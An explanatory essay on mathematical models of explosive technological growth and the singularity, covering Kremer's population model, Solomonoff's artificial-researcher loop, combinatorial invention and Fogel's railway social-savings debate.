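If one technology speeds up another, the second must also speed up the first enough for an explosion to occur. Suppose that computers improve in proportion to the square of software quality, but software improves only in proportion to computer quality raised to the power 0.4. When each technology depends only on the other, multiplying the exponents gives their combined effect, which here is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Because this is below 1, the growth rate eventually falls, even though software has a strong effect on computers.

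Most links in an economy may be of the weaker sort. Sandberg's survey includes the input-output model from economics, in which each industry buys fixed amounts from other industries for every unit it makes. Steelworks need coal, for instance, and mines need steel. Even if people reinvest everything they produce, the economy grows only exponentially, because doubling every industry's output doubles what there is to reinvest. Industries can therefore depend heavily on each other without setting off an explosion.

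### People and their inventions

The best-tested explosive pair is population and technology. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled it with two assumptions. One, from the economist Thomas Malthus, is that land is fixed, so extra people make everyone poorer until the population stops growing, and only better technology can support more people. If land's share of output is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, the population that technology can support rises with the cube of the level of technology. A 10 per cent improvement then supports 33 per cent more people.

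The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. An invention takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a million, so a larger population produces more inventions, and everyone can use them. Kremer therefore makes the percentage growth rate of technology proportional to population. Together, the two assumptions make population's percentage growth rate proportional to population, which gives the φ = 2 curve again.

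By Kremer's figures, the population rose from 720 million in 1750 to 3 billion in 1960, while its growth rate rose from 0.45 to 2 per cent a year. Both more than quadrupled, as the model predicts. The match is looser further back. Between the year 1 and 1750 the population also roughly quadrupled, but its growth rate rose eightfold, and growth was zero or negative around the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that those with larger populations at the start later had faster growth in technology and population. This comparison is better evidence for the model than the population curve, because it could easily have contradicted the model, while many other formulas would fit a single rising curve.

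China and India seem to be counterexamples, since both had huge populations and, for a long time, little research. Kremer accepts that poverty may make people less inventive. A sudden increase in population could then reduce total research, but only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. He argues that this problem disappears over the long run, because in his model technology improves first and the population grows to match it, so income per person and each person's inventiveness stay the same.

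The economist Charles Jones raised a harder objection. Kremer assumes that existing technology makes new inventions proportionally bigger, so technology alone has φ = 1. Jones thought this assumption was arbitrary and inconsistent with the decades after the Second World War, when productivity growth stayed level or fell even though the population was rising. He preferred a φ below 1.

Kremer replied with an extreme case in which existing technology gives inventors no help, so every invention adds the same fixed amount (φ = 0). The population's growth rate is then proportional to the two-thirds power of population instead of to population itself, but population and technology still explode together. Technology that doesn't help inventors can therefore be part of an explosion if it supports more researchers.

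Von Foerster's forecast failed because people began to have fewer children, and a fuller version of Kremer's model allows for this. In that version, population adjusts gradually, so incomes rise, and if richer people have fewer children, population growth eventually falls. After that, the number of potential inventors no longer depends on technology. By Jones's equation, technology's long-run growth rate is then the population growth rate divided by 1 − φ. If φ is 0.5 and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If the population stops growing, technological growth gradually falls towards zero.

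A model's close fit to historical data cannot rule out a break of this kind. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, report that a very simple model accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in world population and economic output over almost two thousand years. But the period they model ends in 1973, just after population growth had peaked. Nearly all the variation in such steep curves also comes from the last few centuries, so a formula can fit very well overall without describing the earlier centuries well.

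### Laboratories and artificial researchers

Machines could take over the part that extra people used to play. In another model that Sandberg describes, the partners are knowledge and capital, meaning the machines and buildings that people use in production and research. With the number of workers fixed, knowledge (A) grows according to

A' = B·K^β·A^θ

where K is capital and B is a constant. The exponent θ measures how much existing knowledge helps research, and β measures how much better-equipped laboratories help. More knowledge also makes the economy richer, and people invest part of the extra income in more capital.

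If the exponents on knowledge (θ) and capital (β) are both 0.6, growth slows when either one accumulates alone. But capital grows roughly in step with knowledge, so the exponents add up to 1.2 and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. This happens when θ + β > 1, even if the population doesn't grow.

According to Kendiukhov, economists have made little use of explosive models, partly because they lacked evidence for them and partly because the models need returns that do not diminish. The postwar record gives some support to this caution. Knowledge and capital grew a great deal, and the number of researchers grew too, so a sum above 1 should have made productivity growth speed up, but Jones found that it had not. Kremer notes that temporary factors or poor measurement may have hidden an acceleration. That is possible, but it gives little reason to think one occurred.

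The equation also assumes that equipment can make up for missing people. On that assumption, a laboratory with a fixed staff could make discoveries at any speed if it had enough microscopes. In a real laboratory, microscopes beyond a certain number would sit unused unless machines could also operate them and interpret the results.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modeled what would happen once machines came close to human ability. He expected machine intelligence to become cheaper than human intelligence. Training the first machine might be expensive, but copying it would spread the cost. The model's two main quantities are C, the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x, the computing power that a dollar buys. People spend a fixed amount, R, on artificial researchers each year, so the community grows by R·x a year. The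 time x takes to double is inversely proportional to C, so a community twice as large doubles computing power per dollar in half the time.

Without the loop, nothing dramatic happens. If the community stays at its original size, computing power doubles every four years. If computing power stays constant, the community grows by the same amount each year. With both links in place, Sandberg gives these dates:

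| Artificial researchers added in the first year, as a share of the original community | Years until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 4.62 |
| 10 per cent | 11.11 |
| 1 per cent | 21.51 |

Solving the equation as Sandberg prints it puts the explosion slightly earlier, at about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, but the pattern is the same. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the explosion take less than five times as long. A government that cut budgets this much to prevent the explosion would delay it by about 17 years.

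Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls the underlying idea "Solomonoff's law" and takes his wording from Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so all the doublings fit into four years. Hutter notes that Moore's law would then, in a sense, imply its own breakdown, because progress would speed up rather than slow down as people usually expect. He thinks today's computers are so far from physical limits that merely approaching those limits would transform the world.

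These models explain why Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, singles out copyable minds. He concludes that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, and that growth would probably become extremely rapid if people could copy skilled human or artificial minds cheaply. He suggests looking for feedback loops with increasing returns as a possible early sign. When the returns are small, however, radical growth can take centuries to arrive.

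### Inventions made from other inventions

All these models represent technology with one or two numbers. Other models count separate inventions that people can combine. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares the process to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. New ideas come from pairs of old ones, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and a thousand make 499,500. If a fixed share of the pairs proved useful each year, the number of new ideas per year would grow roughly with the square of the number of existing ideas.

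The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the things that people could make next, given what they already have, the "adjacent possible". In the early twentieth century, when Robert Goddard was working on rockets, the adjacent possible did not yet include a smartphone app, because nobody had a smartphone to run it on. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turn this idea into an equation. Let M be the number of kinds of goods. Then

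increase in M = P × (α₁ × single goods + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × threes + α₄ × fours)

The α's are the chances that modifying one good, or combining two, three or four, gives a useful new one. They get smaller for larger combinations, and P scales them all up or down. As an example of combining two goods, Koppl and colleagues give the glider and the internal combustion engine, which together made the aeroplane.

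The equation gives a very long period of slow growth followed by a sudden takeoff, although the rule never changes. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a random version and proved what causes the takeoff. If people can only modify single items, each existing item gives one more opportunity. The average wait for the next invention is then proportional to 1/n when there are n items. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no finite total, and the number of items grows exponentially. If people can also combine two items, the waits eventually shrink at least as fast as 1/n². The sum 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + … has a finite total, so infinitely many inventions fit into a finite time.

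In a worked example, people start with 10 items and can combine any number of them, but each extra item in a combination makes it a hundred times less likely to succeed. The explosion comes after 241.73 units of time on average. The first new item takes about 9.6 units. Getting from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 units, or four-fifths of the total. Going from 100 items to infinity takes about 47 units, of which the part after 1,000 items takes 0.005.

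Losing old technologies does not prevent the explosion unless the whole collection dies out early. Cars put carriage makers and harness shops out of business, so Steel and colleagues let every item disappear with a constant probability. Losses grow in proportion to the number of items, but opportunities for combination grow faster. This result depends on how technologies disappear. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions work in which ageing prevents the singularity in some cases. It also derives a date for the singularity when nothing ages, and in that derivation each extra item at the start halves the time remaining.

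Strictly, the equation that Koppl and colleagues use never reaches infinity, because it moves forward in whole steps and each step adds a finite number of goods, however large. *The TAP equation* (2022), which studies several versions of the equation, treats this as a side effect of using steps, since the paper's continuous approximations all reach infinity at a finite date.

The more serious problem is that people have limited time to try out the combinations. A thousand goods make about 41 billion groups of four, and the equation gives each group a fixed chance of success in every period, so the number of trials can rise without limit. Weitzman's main conclusion is that the final limit on growth is people's ability to turn a great abundance of possible ideas into usable ones, more than their ability to come up with ideas.

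Koppl and colleagues matched their model to estimates of world output from the year 1 to 2015, but they had nine parameters to set and took population from the historical record instead of having the model produce it. Population rose steeply in the same centuries as output, so part of the rise in the model's output came from the data they put in.

Even unlimited testing need not lead to an explosion. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) links the combining of ideas with the increasing rarity of better ones. Suppose that each extra point of quality makes a recipe ten times harder to find. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand recipes, since each ingredient can be in or out, and the best recipe will probably score about 3. Twenty ingredients allow about a million, and the best will probably score about 6. Doubling the ingredients squares the number of recipes but only doubles the quality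 of the best one. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the best recipe's quality does too.

The large number of combinations is therefore poor evidence for an explosion. These recipes could lead to one only if better recipes also helped people find new ingredients faster.

### When improvements get harder

In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's essay, Hanson attacked the assumption that improvements stay equally hard. People usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by less and less. Some people imagine an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter. If each improvement were equally hard, the engineer would finish each one sooner than the last, and its intelligence would reach infinity at a finite date.

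The coupling model shows how much harder the task has to become. Suppose that an AI twice as able works twice as fast.

- If each doubling of ability also makes the next doubling twice as hard, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.
- If the next doubling is four times as hard, it takes twice as long as the last.
- If it is only one and a half times as hard, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and all of them fit into four times the length of the first.

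Improvements can therefore get harder without stopping an explosion, as long as they get harder more slowly than the improved tools get better. Hanson thought the evidence from computing showed that they get harder at least as fast. For decades, computers had made engineers effectively smarter, but Moore's law had not accelerated, because the engineers' design tasks had become harder too.

This is good evidence about partial automation, but the engineers' brains hadn't changed and computers did only some of the work. If human thinking set the pace, better tools could have had little effect on that pace until they replaced the thinking too. Kendiukhov and Solomonoff include this change in their models.

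Hanson also argued that a jump in intelligence would not by itself raise the growth rate. If people thought twice as fast, some kinds of production would become cheaper and output would jump, but only once. He accepted that growth rates may rise with the size of the economy, but that would have been true for thousands of years, so he saw no reason to expect growth to accelerate faster than it has in the past. His argument holds for a single improvement that comes from outside the loop. It doesn't apply to Solomonoff's model, in which each improvement enlarges the research community that makes the next one.

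In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of the hypothesis need strong evidence for sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence and have not supplied it. His evidence includes an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

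An 18-fold rise in difficulty would not necessarily prevent an explosion, because the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold over the same decades. If the researchers had been programs, and their number had grown in proportion to computing power, research effort would have grown many thousands of times more than the difficulty did. The explosion fails only if extra computing power adds very little to research. On these figures, a millionfold increase in computing power would have to multiply useful research by about 18, roughly the fifth root of a million, to keep the growth rate steady, and anything above that would speed growth up.

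Thorstad also answers that enormous increases in computing power may bring only modest increases in intelligence. In several fields, including chess and weather forecasting, performance has improved by roughly equal steps while computing power has multiplied. Vinge had imagined a similar obstacle in 1998, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. He offered this as a hypothetical explanation that analysts might give in 2050 if superhuman machines had never arrived because every attempt to build very large software systems had failed.

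A logarithmic limit does not always stop acceleration. If improvements stayed equally hard, and the growth rate of hardware were proportional to the quality of software, growth would follow the double exponential in Kendiukhov's model, with each doubling taking less time than the last. If improvements instead became harder, as they have for chips, the same limit would eventually slow growth. Thorstad's two arguments are therefore stronger together than either is alone. They leave open how well a chess rating or the accuracy of a forecast measures a machine's usefulness in research. An improvement that looks small on these measures could let an AI finish a research task that it previously always failed.

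### Slow partners

Max More, another philosopher in the 1998 exchange, accepted that people would build machines with human-level intelligence, but predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He expected superintelligence to speed up the whole economy, though not abruptly. Even very fast minds would need to run experiments and wait for the results. They would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would move at their usual speed. Businesses had used computers for decades before clear gains in productivity appeared, because companies first had to reorganise their work around them.

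With a small change, Hutter's example produces a temporary acceleration instead of an explosion. Suppose that the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, of which researchers spend a year and a half thinking and half a year waiting for a factory to make the new chips. Each doubling halves the thinking time but leaves the wait unchanged. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.875 years and about 0.69 years, approaching six months. Growth accelerates for a while and then settles into an exponential four times as fast as before. Any delay that doesn't shrink, however short, has this effect. If the factory needed only a tenth of the original two years, the final growth would be ten times as fast as at the start, but still exponential.

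An explosion therefore needs every essential step to speed up, including manufacturing and experiments, so it matters whether AI can improve only software or also chips and chip factories. More thinking can't replace a chip that a factory hasn't finished. The formulas with exponents leave out this limit, because in them a fast-growing technology can always make up for a slow-growing one.

Vinge doubted that slow partners would hold superhuman minds back for long. He thought such minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people left behind. He also expected new technologies to become so much better than the old ones, and so easy to install, that people would adopt them even after investing enormous sums in the old ones. He made clear that these were conjectures, and he hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer. The first conjecture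 also depends on somebody building the new infrastructure, and at the beginning only the slow people and factories would be available to do it.

Koppl and colleagues argue that institutions can slow the takeoff but not prevent it. They retell a Roman story about a craftsman who showed the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. Once the emperor was sure nobody else knew the secret, he had the man killed, because the invention might have made gold worthless. Seizures and prohibitions of this kind lower P in the equation, but takeoff is still certain eventually, even if P is very low. That conclusion holds only if P does not keep falling. If a fixed number of inspectors must approve every new product, each candidate's chance of approval in a given year falls as the number of candidates grows. The number of products then rises by the same amount every year, no matter how many combinations are possible.

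Other inventions can also remove a bottleneck. Sandberg describes a model in which a city's wealth and innovation grow faster than its size. This makes its growth explosive until it runs short of resources, when it collapses unless an innovation lifts the limit. Each such innovation allows a new round of explosive growth, which reaches the next shortage sooner. If wealth scales with size to the power of 1.2, a city that has grown tenfold has 37 per cent less time to find the next solution. Separate breakthroughs can therefore keep an explosion going, but only if they arrive in time, at ever shorter intervals.

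A surge could still be enormous. Hanson has doubts about an explosion, but in his model of computers replacing workers, the economy would double in months instead of years. This is partly because factories can make more machine workers whenever there is demand for them, while human workers take years to grow up. He got this result without assuming that technological progress would speed up as the economy grew.

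## Why do many useful inventions not add up to a singularity?

Most useful inventions improve people's lives without speeding up further invention. A better painkiller relieves pain, but it doesn't help people design chips or engines any faster. A spinoff is a useful product that comes from a technology but does little to speed up the development of more technology. Thousands of spinoffs could make people very rich while technology kept doubling at the same pace.

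Extra cable channels, more mobile-phone masts and telephone lines to remote places are all useful, but Broderick (2001) calls them "merely additive" in *Excerpts from The Spike* ("the Spike" is his name for the singularity). He also notes that people credited the fax machine, the photocopier and the internet with helping to bring down Soviet communism. An invention can therefore have large political effects and still do little to help people make further inventions.

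Some inventions, at the other extreme, improve many others. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg named these general-purpose technologies in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which first appeared in 1992. Such a technology has uses in many industries, keeps getting better, and makes research in those industries more productive. The steam engine, the electric motor and the computer chip are the usual examples. New uses for the technology also encourage further improvements to it. For example, a better electric motor makes it worth designing new machine tools, and sales of those tools make it worth improving the motor again.

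A general-purpose technology therefore meets the interaction condition, but it need not cause explosive growth. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, by Trajtenberg and Elhanan Helpman, models what happens when new ones keep arriving. Each arrival leads people to invest in the other things they need to use it. Output grows slowly or even falls until enough of these exist, and then it grows faster. Then the next technology arrives and the cycle starts again. If a new one came every 50 years and each eventually doubled output, average growth would stay at 1.4 per cent a year indefinitely. Growth could become explosive only if each technology also brought the next one sooner, or brought a larger gain than the last.

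Three questions help to show where an invention falls between these extremes.

- **Does it speed up further invention?** Without this, there is no feedback loop, however much people enjoy the product.
- **Does it do so across fields?** A tool that helps only its own field soon has to wait for materials, instruments or ideas from elsewhere.
- **Does it change who or what makes the decisions?** These include an engineer's choice of what to try next as well as a government's choice of policy. An invention that only carries out human decisions faster still has to wait for people to make them.

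The answers are matters of degree. Even a clear yes to all three questions would not prove that a singularity was coming, because the coupling between technologies must also be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of the problems.

### Fast factories and slow designers

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with mature molecular manufacturing, in his 1998 reply to Vinge, illustrates the third question well. Molecular manufacturing builds things by putting molecules in place one at a time. Bostrom assumed that its mature form would include an assembler, a machine that could build nearly anything from a design.

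He considered each technology without the other. With molecular manufacturing but no superintelligence, he expected very fast progress by the standards of the time, but not a singularity. Somebody would still have to design the complicated machines and medical instruments the assemblers would build, and he thought the design problems would be huge. He supposed it would take several years before people made most things this way.

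Assemblers could multiply quickly. If each could copy itself in a day, one assembler would become about a billion after a month. But the doubling time would stay at one day until materials or energy ran short, so this would be ordinary exponential growth in the number of machines, with no increase in the range of things people know how to build.

Suppose a new machine takes ten years to design and two to build. An assembler that cut the building time to a day would shorten the project from twelve years to about ten, while a superintelligence that cut the design time to a day would shorten it to about two. Bostrom's argument depends on design taking up most of the work of making new technology, as it does in this example. This is more plausible for a surgical robot than for a bridge, which may take longer to build than to design, so that the assembler could save more time.

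In the same exchange, Sandberg similarly wrote that people who could make powerful tiny devices would not necessarily know how to use them efficiently, and that making something useful might be very hard. Another participant applied the idea to computers. If programmers can now imitate the mind of a small insect, a millionfold increase in speed and memory will let them run many such minds very fast, but they will need better designs to produce anything more intelligent.

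Fast building could speed up design too. Engineers do much of their careful calculation because prototypes are expensive. If they could make a thousand versions of a pump overnight, they could test them all and keep the best, though someone would still have to choose which thousand to make. This would weaken Bostrom's argument as it applies to pumps. Fast building would help much less with a medical implant, because patients would still have to live with the implant for years before anyone knew whether it was safe.

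Bostrom thought there might still be a singularity with superintelligence but no molecular manufacturing. Some of the most extreme possibilities, such as turning the Earth into a giant computer within days, would be missing, but he thought important features of the world could still change radically in a very short time, especially if thinking and experience count among them. More found this case less impressive. He expected physical change to take time unless advanced robots and molecular manufacturing came before the superintelligence.

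Bostrom didn't expect either situation to last. He thought that a superintelligence could quickly develop molecular manufacturing, and that molecular manufacturing would make it easy to build computers more powerful than the brain. Programmers might then produce intelligent software within a few years, though he said there was no way to be sure. If the software proved too hard to write, people might scan outstanding human brains and run them as programs at high speed. The singularity would be delayed only if both routes failed. He therefore thought molecular manufacturing would probably lead to a singularity, but only through the minds it made possible.

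### A golden age and an end of progress

Vinge went further, arguing in 1993 that progress might stop altogether without greater-than-human minds. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected computers to keep improving until the early 2000s and then level off, because nobody could automate the design work that better computers required. People would still have some very powerful machines, and Vinge wrote that this "would likely be seen as a golden age," but it would also be an end of progress.

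Vinge gave some reasons why a singularity might never happen, even with many useful inventions. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued that machines could not think in the way people do. Single nerve cells might also do far more computing than most researchers believed. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but if the minority were right about nerve cells, the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge compared a future without a singularity to one predicted by the biologist Gunther Stent, who had himself said that superhuman intelligence would upset his forecast.

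Vinge and Bostrom agree that design is the bottleneck. Bostrom expected very fast progress to continue even if the bottleneck remained, while Vinge expected that progress to run out.

Hanson rejected the idea that progress must stop. One person can handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand things that no member understands alone and run systems that no one person could manage. If a design becomes too complicated for ten engineers, a company can divide it among a hundred.

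The history of computer chips supports Hanson in the short run, because chips kept improving long after the date when Vinge thought they might level off. Companies managed this partly by employing many more researchers. But once there are no more people to hire, progress slows, as in Jones's growth equation. Vinge may therefore have been right that progress would slow, but his date was too early. His forecast also leaves out a middle case, in which machines never exceed people but do enough routine design work to keep progress steady.

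Other writers use "singularity" more broadly, for any radical change that technology brings to society. By their usage, a world with molecular manufacturing would count even if no machine could think. This usage has some merit, because a person who could suddenly have almost any object for the price of its raw materials might not care how long the next design took. But it would also cover antibiotics and electric light, which both changed life radically, so the word would no longer indicate whether technological progress was about to accelerate.

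### Seven inventions compared

The table applies the three questions to some inventions that people have expected to transform the world. The answers are judgements, and most depend on how people use the invention.

| Invention | Does it speed up further invention? | Across fields? | Does it change who or what decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Somewhat, through bigger markets and easier travel | Yes, but weakly | No |
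| Nuclear power | Little, unless energy becomes much cheaper | Little | No |
| Longer lifespans | Yes, mostly once | Yes | No, the same people decide for longer |
| Genetic engineering | Yes in biology, and more widely if it raises intelligence | Only if it raises intelligence | Only if it raises intelligence |
| Molecular manufacturing | Yes, by making prototypes and computers cheap | Yes | No |
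| Brain emulation | Yes, because people could copy researchers | Yes | Partly, since the copies still have human minds |
| Automated research | Yes | Yes, if it isn't confined to one field | Yes, if machines choose what to study |

A nuclear reactor supplies the same electricity as a coal-fired power station, so its contribution to research depends mainly on how much cheaper it makes electricity. Nearly free energy would help research more, because it would also make computing cheaper. But reactors would then be only one part of the feedback loop, and people would still have to supply the designs.

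Longer lives would help research, because scientists could work for longer after their training. If a scientist who trains until 25 could work until 105 instead of 65, the share of her life up to retirement that she gives to research would rise from 62 to 76 per cent. This is a one-time gain of about a quarter. Extending life again would raise the share further, but each extension would add less, because the share can never exceed 100 per cent. Longer lives could help more than this if the knowledge built up over a longer career made people better at research, though older scientists might also hold on to their old ideas.

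The answer varies most for genetic engineering, because it depends on what is engineered. A drought-resistant crop is a spinoff by the definition above, although it could save millions of lives. Raising human intelligence is one of Vinge's four routes to a singularity, and it could create a feedback loop, since smarter people could find better ways to raise intelligence. But if the method works only on embryos, each round would take twenty years or more, because the children must first grow up and learn enough to do research.

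Brain emulation means copying a human brain in enough detail to run it as a program. It would matter even if it produced no new kind of mind, because if one good engineer could be copied a million times, the supply of designers would be limited only by the computers available to run them. Automated research goes further if the machines also choose the problems. A program that can only search for new alloys would speed up one field until progress there depended on advances in others. "Automated research" can therefore describe either a useful laboratory tool or the main part of a feedback loop.

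### How much did railways add?

Railways are the best case for testing these judgements, because economists have argued about their value for more than sixty years. Historians once regarded railways as indispensable to American growth. The economic historian Robert Fogel tried to measure their contribution in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964).

His method was to calculate a "social saving". As Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, explains, this is the extra amount that society would have to pay to do the same things without the invention:

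social saving = (old cost − new cost) × quantity after the invention

If a million people buy something for $8 that would have cost $10 without the invention, the social saving is $2 million. Fogel asked what it would have cost in 1890 to ship the same goods between the same places by canal, river and wagon instead of by rail.

He pointed out that wide use is poor evidence of importance. If trains had been only slightly cheaper than boats and otherwise just as good, they would have taken nearly all the traffic but added almost nothing to national income. The saving from trains depends on what would have replaced them. It would have been more than a third of national income if wagons had been the only alternative, but it was far smaller because goods could also travel by canal and river.

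For long-distance farm trade, Fogel studied wheat, corn, beef and pork. He sampled 30 of the 825 possible routes between cities in the West and the East, and compared the cost of each by rail and by water. He then added the costs of slower journeys, lost cargoes, frozen canals and extra wagon trips. The railways' saving came to 0.6 per cent of national output, according to a review of the book by the economic historian Lance Davis. Even if the railways had charged nothing, the saving would have been only 1.3 per cent. Davis notes as a blemish that Fogel set up a mathematical problem to find the cheapest routes but assumed the answer instead of solving it.

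Local farm trade was harder to assess, since many farms existed only because a railway ran nearby. Shipping their crops by wagon could have cost several times what the crops were worth. Fogel therefore also estimated how much farmland people would have abandoned, and put the loss at about 2.1 per cent of output. Using detailed maps, he worked out that another 5,000 miles of canals would have been worth building. With those canals and better roads, the loss fell to about 1 per cent. His upper limit for all freight was 4.7 per cent of output in 1890, not including passengers.

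Davis sums up the result by saying that, without the railway, Americans would have reached their 1 January 1890 income by 31 March of that year. That makes the effect look smaller than Fogel's upper limit of 4.7 per cent does. If income per person grew by 2 per cent a year, three months of growth would be worth about 0.5 per cent, close to the figure for long-distance farm trade alone. A loss of 4.7 per cent would have taken more than two years to make up.

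Fogel also examined whether railways drove industrial growth by buying industry's products. Railway purchases accounted for less than 3 per cent of the change in manufacturing between 1843 and 1860. Their share of the growth was about 25 per cent in transport equipment and 17 per cent in iron, but about 5 per cent or less in coal, lumber and machinery. Davis remarks that crediting iron stoves with the growth of the iron industry would make as much sense as crediting railways.

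Some critics thought the social saving was too high because it counted every actual journey at the old price, when people would have made fewer journeys if travel had cost more. Leunig reports that when James Boyd and Gary Walton corrected for this, the saving on passenger travel fell by 45 per cent. Fogel accepted the criticism, which would have cut his own figure for farm freight by 28 per cent.

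The most relevant criticism is that the method left out how railways benefited other industries. Paul David argued that cheap transport let factories grow, and that larger factories could make things more cheaply. He suggested that the full benefit might be ten times the social saving. Leunig calls this a very strong claim and notes that David named no industries, but gives an example himself. By 1897 the mail-order company Sears had a 786-page catalogue, and it could sell at that scale only because trains delivered goods quickly and reliably across the country.

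Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, measured a benefit of this kind. They used census records of manufacturing in each American county to compare counties whose access to markets improved a lot with counties where it improved less. Manufacturers typically spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. Under the paper's assumptions, an extra dollar of spending would therefore have produced more than a dollar's worth of goods, so many manufacturers were producing too little. Railways encouraged these manufacturers to expand, which created a gain that transport costs did not reflect.

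Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railways, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 per cent lower, even with the same population. This is in addition to Fogel's direct saving, which they put at 2.7 per cent by adding his figures for long-distance and local farm trade, so the total is about three times his. If the lack of railways had also reduced immigration, they estimate that the loss would have been 27 per cent. They also find that the extra canals Fogel proposed would have made up for only a small part of the loss. The railway companies received just 7 per cent of the yearly return that society earned on the money invested in them.

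So Fogel probably underestimated the railways' contribution by a wide margin, mainly because of how they interacted with other industries. But even a 27 per cent gain is a higher level of output, not a growth rate that keeps rising. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that the gains came mostly from producing more, and much less from getting more out of the same materials and labour. The larger American population was not a pure gain in potential inventors, because the immigrants would otherwise have lived somewhere else.

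Their study compares counties with each other, so it would miss any effect on invention from ideas that spread equally to every county. Trains carried letters, journals and engineers, which may well have helped research. But for railways to cause an explosion, better trains would have had to help people invent still better trains, or the other technologies that trains needed, at an ever faster pace. Nothing in these estimates indicates that they did.

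### When small inventions might cross a threshold

The best objection to this approach is that it judges inventions one at a time. Inventions that each look like a spinoff may together speed up research enough to start an explosion. Applying the three questions to a single railway line, telephone or computer would then miss it.

Broderick retells an argument of this kind by Daniel Clemmensen, who describes new tools such as the printing press as thresholds. These tools spread information and also help human brains work better. In his account, progress is exponential between thresholds, and each threshold raises the rate. Eventually people cross one that lets them produce more thresholds in quick succession, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Clemmensen expected this to happen through the internet, and Broderick suggested that a network of minds and machines might reach the critical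 size around 2006. Clemmensen offered his mathematics only as an analogy. He also assumes the important step, that one of the thresholds will begin to produce others, without giving a reason for it.

Vinge's version of the argument is better supported. He thought that computer networks and better interfaces, although they seemed more mundane than artificial intelligence, might lead to a singularity first. He argued that every improvement in how people find and share information is, in a sense, an increase in their intelligence, though the people who make these improvements often don't see them that way. He believed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. His best example was the internet. He thought that the computer systems it ran on would have collapsed under their own complexity if administrators had not been able to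 ask one another for help on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

Vinge recommended developing an interface that would give people access to computers and networks wherever they were. Billions of people now carry one. Smartphones have changed how people work and spend their time, but they have not by themselves given their users the superhuman intelligence Vinge had in mind. This is some evidence that a small improvement in people's access to computers is not enough to produce such intelligence, though smartphones may still be one of several things needed.

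A threshold could stay hidden because the effect of each invention depends on how many others already exist. A research project might have ten steps that each take a year. If a new tool does one step almost instantly, the project takes nine years, and research is about 11 per cent faster. Later tools remove other steps in the same way. The ninth cuts the project from two years to one, which doubles the speed. The tenth removes the last year, so the project takes almost no time. Although every tool saves the same amount of work, someone who measured the first few would badly underestimate the effect of the last.

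Railways are again a real example, on a smaller scale. Leunig reports that the busiest main lines accounted for only 8 per cent of the social saving in Albert Fishlow's study of American railways, because many of them ran beside good canals. The most valuable lines were the ones that replaced wagons. A link that removes the last slow stretch of a journey can be worth far more than you would expect from its length or traffic.

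The ten-step project also shows how inventions can be numerous and still not add up to a singularity. If the last step is a human decision or a long medical trial that nobody can shorten, another thousand tools for the other nine steps will not shorten it. This is why the third question matters so much for the argument from accumulation.

If people make one invention a year and each raises output by 1 per cent, then after a century output is 2.7 times as large and still growing by 1 per cent a year. These inventions are spinoffs, and they would have the same effect in any order.

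Now suppose that each invention also shortens the wait for the next one by 1 per cent. The first wait is a year, the second 0.99 years, the third about 0.98 years, and so on. The waits add up to 100 years, so the formula gives an infinite number of inventions within a century. After 50 years, people would have about 69 inventions instead of 50, and they might attribute the difference to a few unusually productive decades.

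Some real inventions help researchers and others don't, and problems also get harder. Suppose each invention that helps researchers shortens the wait for the next invention by 1 per cent, while every invention leaves the next problem 0.2 per cent harder. If one invention in ten helps researchers, the waits slowly get longer. If three in ten do, the waits get shorter, and all of them together add up to about 980 years. The waits start to shorten once more than roughly one in five inventions helps researchers. A society could pass that point without making any famous discovery, because more of its inventions became tools for other inventors.

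The argument from accumulation is right in this sense. Johansen and Sornette write as if each innovation contributed to the larger process of growth, but in this example the total number of inventions doesn't determine whether growth becomes explosive. A society that produces a thousand spinoffs a year can be further from explosive growth than one that produces a hundred research tools, especially if people who could have been making tools spend their time on spinoffs.

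The most direct evidence that ordinary inventions are close to adding up to a singularity would be that the same number of researchers, with the same budget, were solving problems of similar importance in less and less time, in several fields at once. A long list of inventions would not be enough, nor would faster progress from a growing number of researchers.

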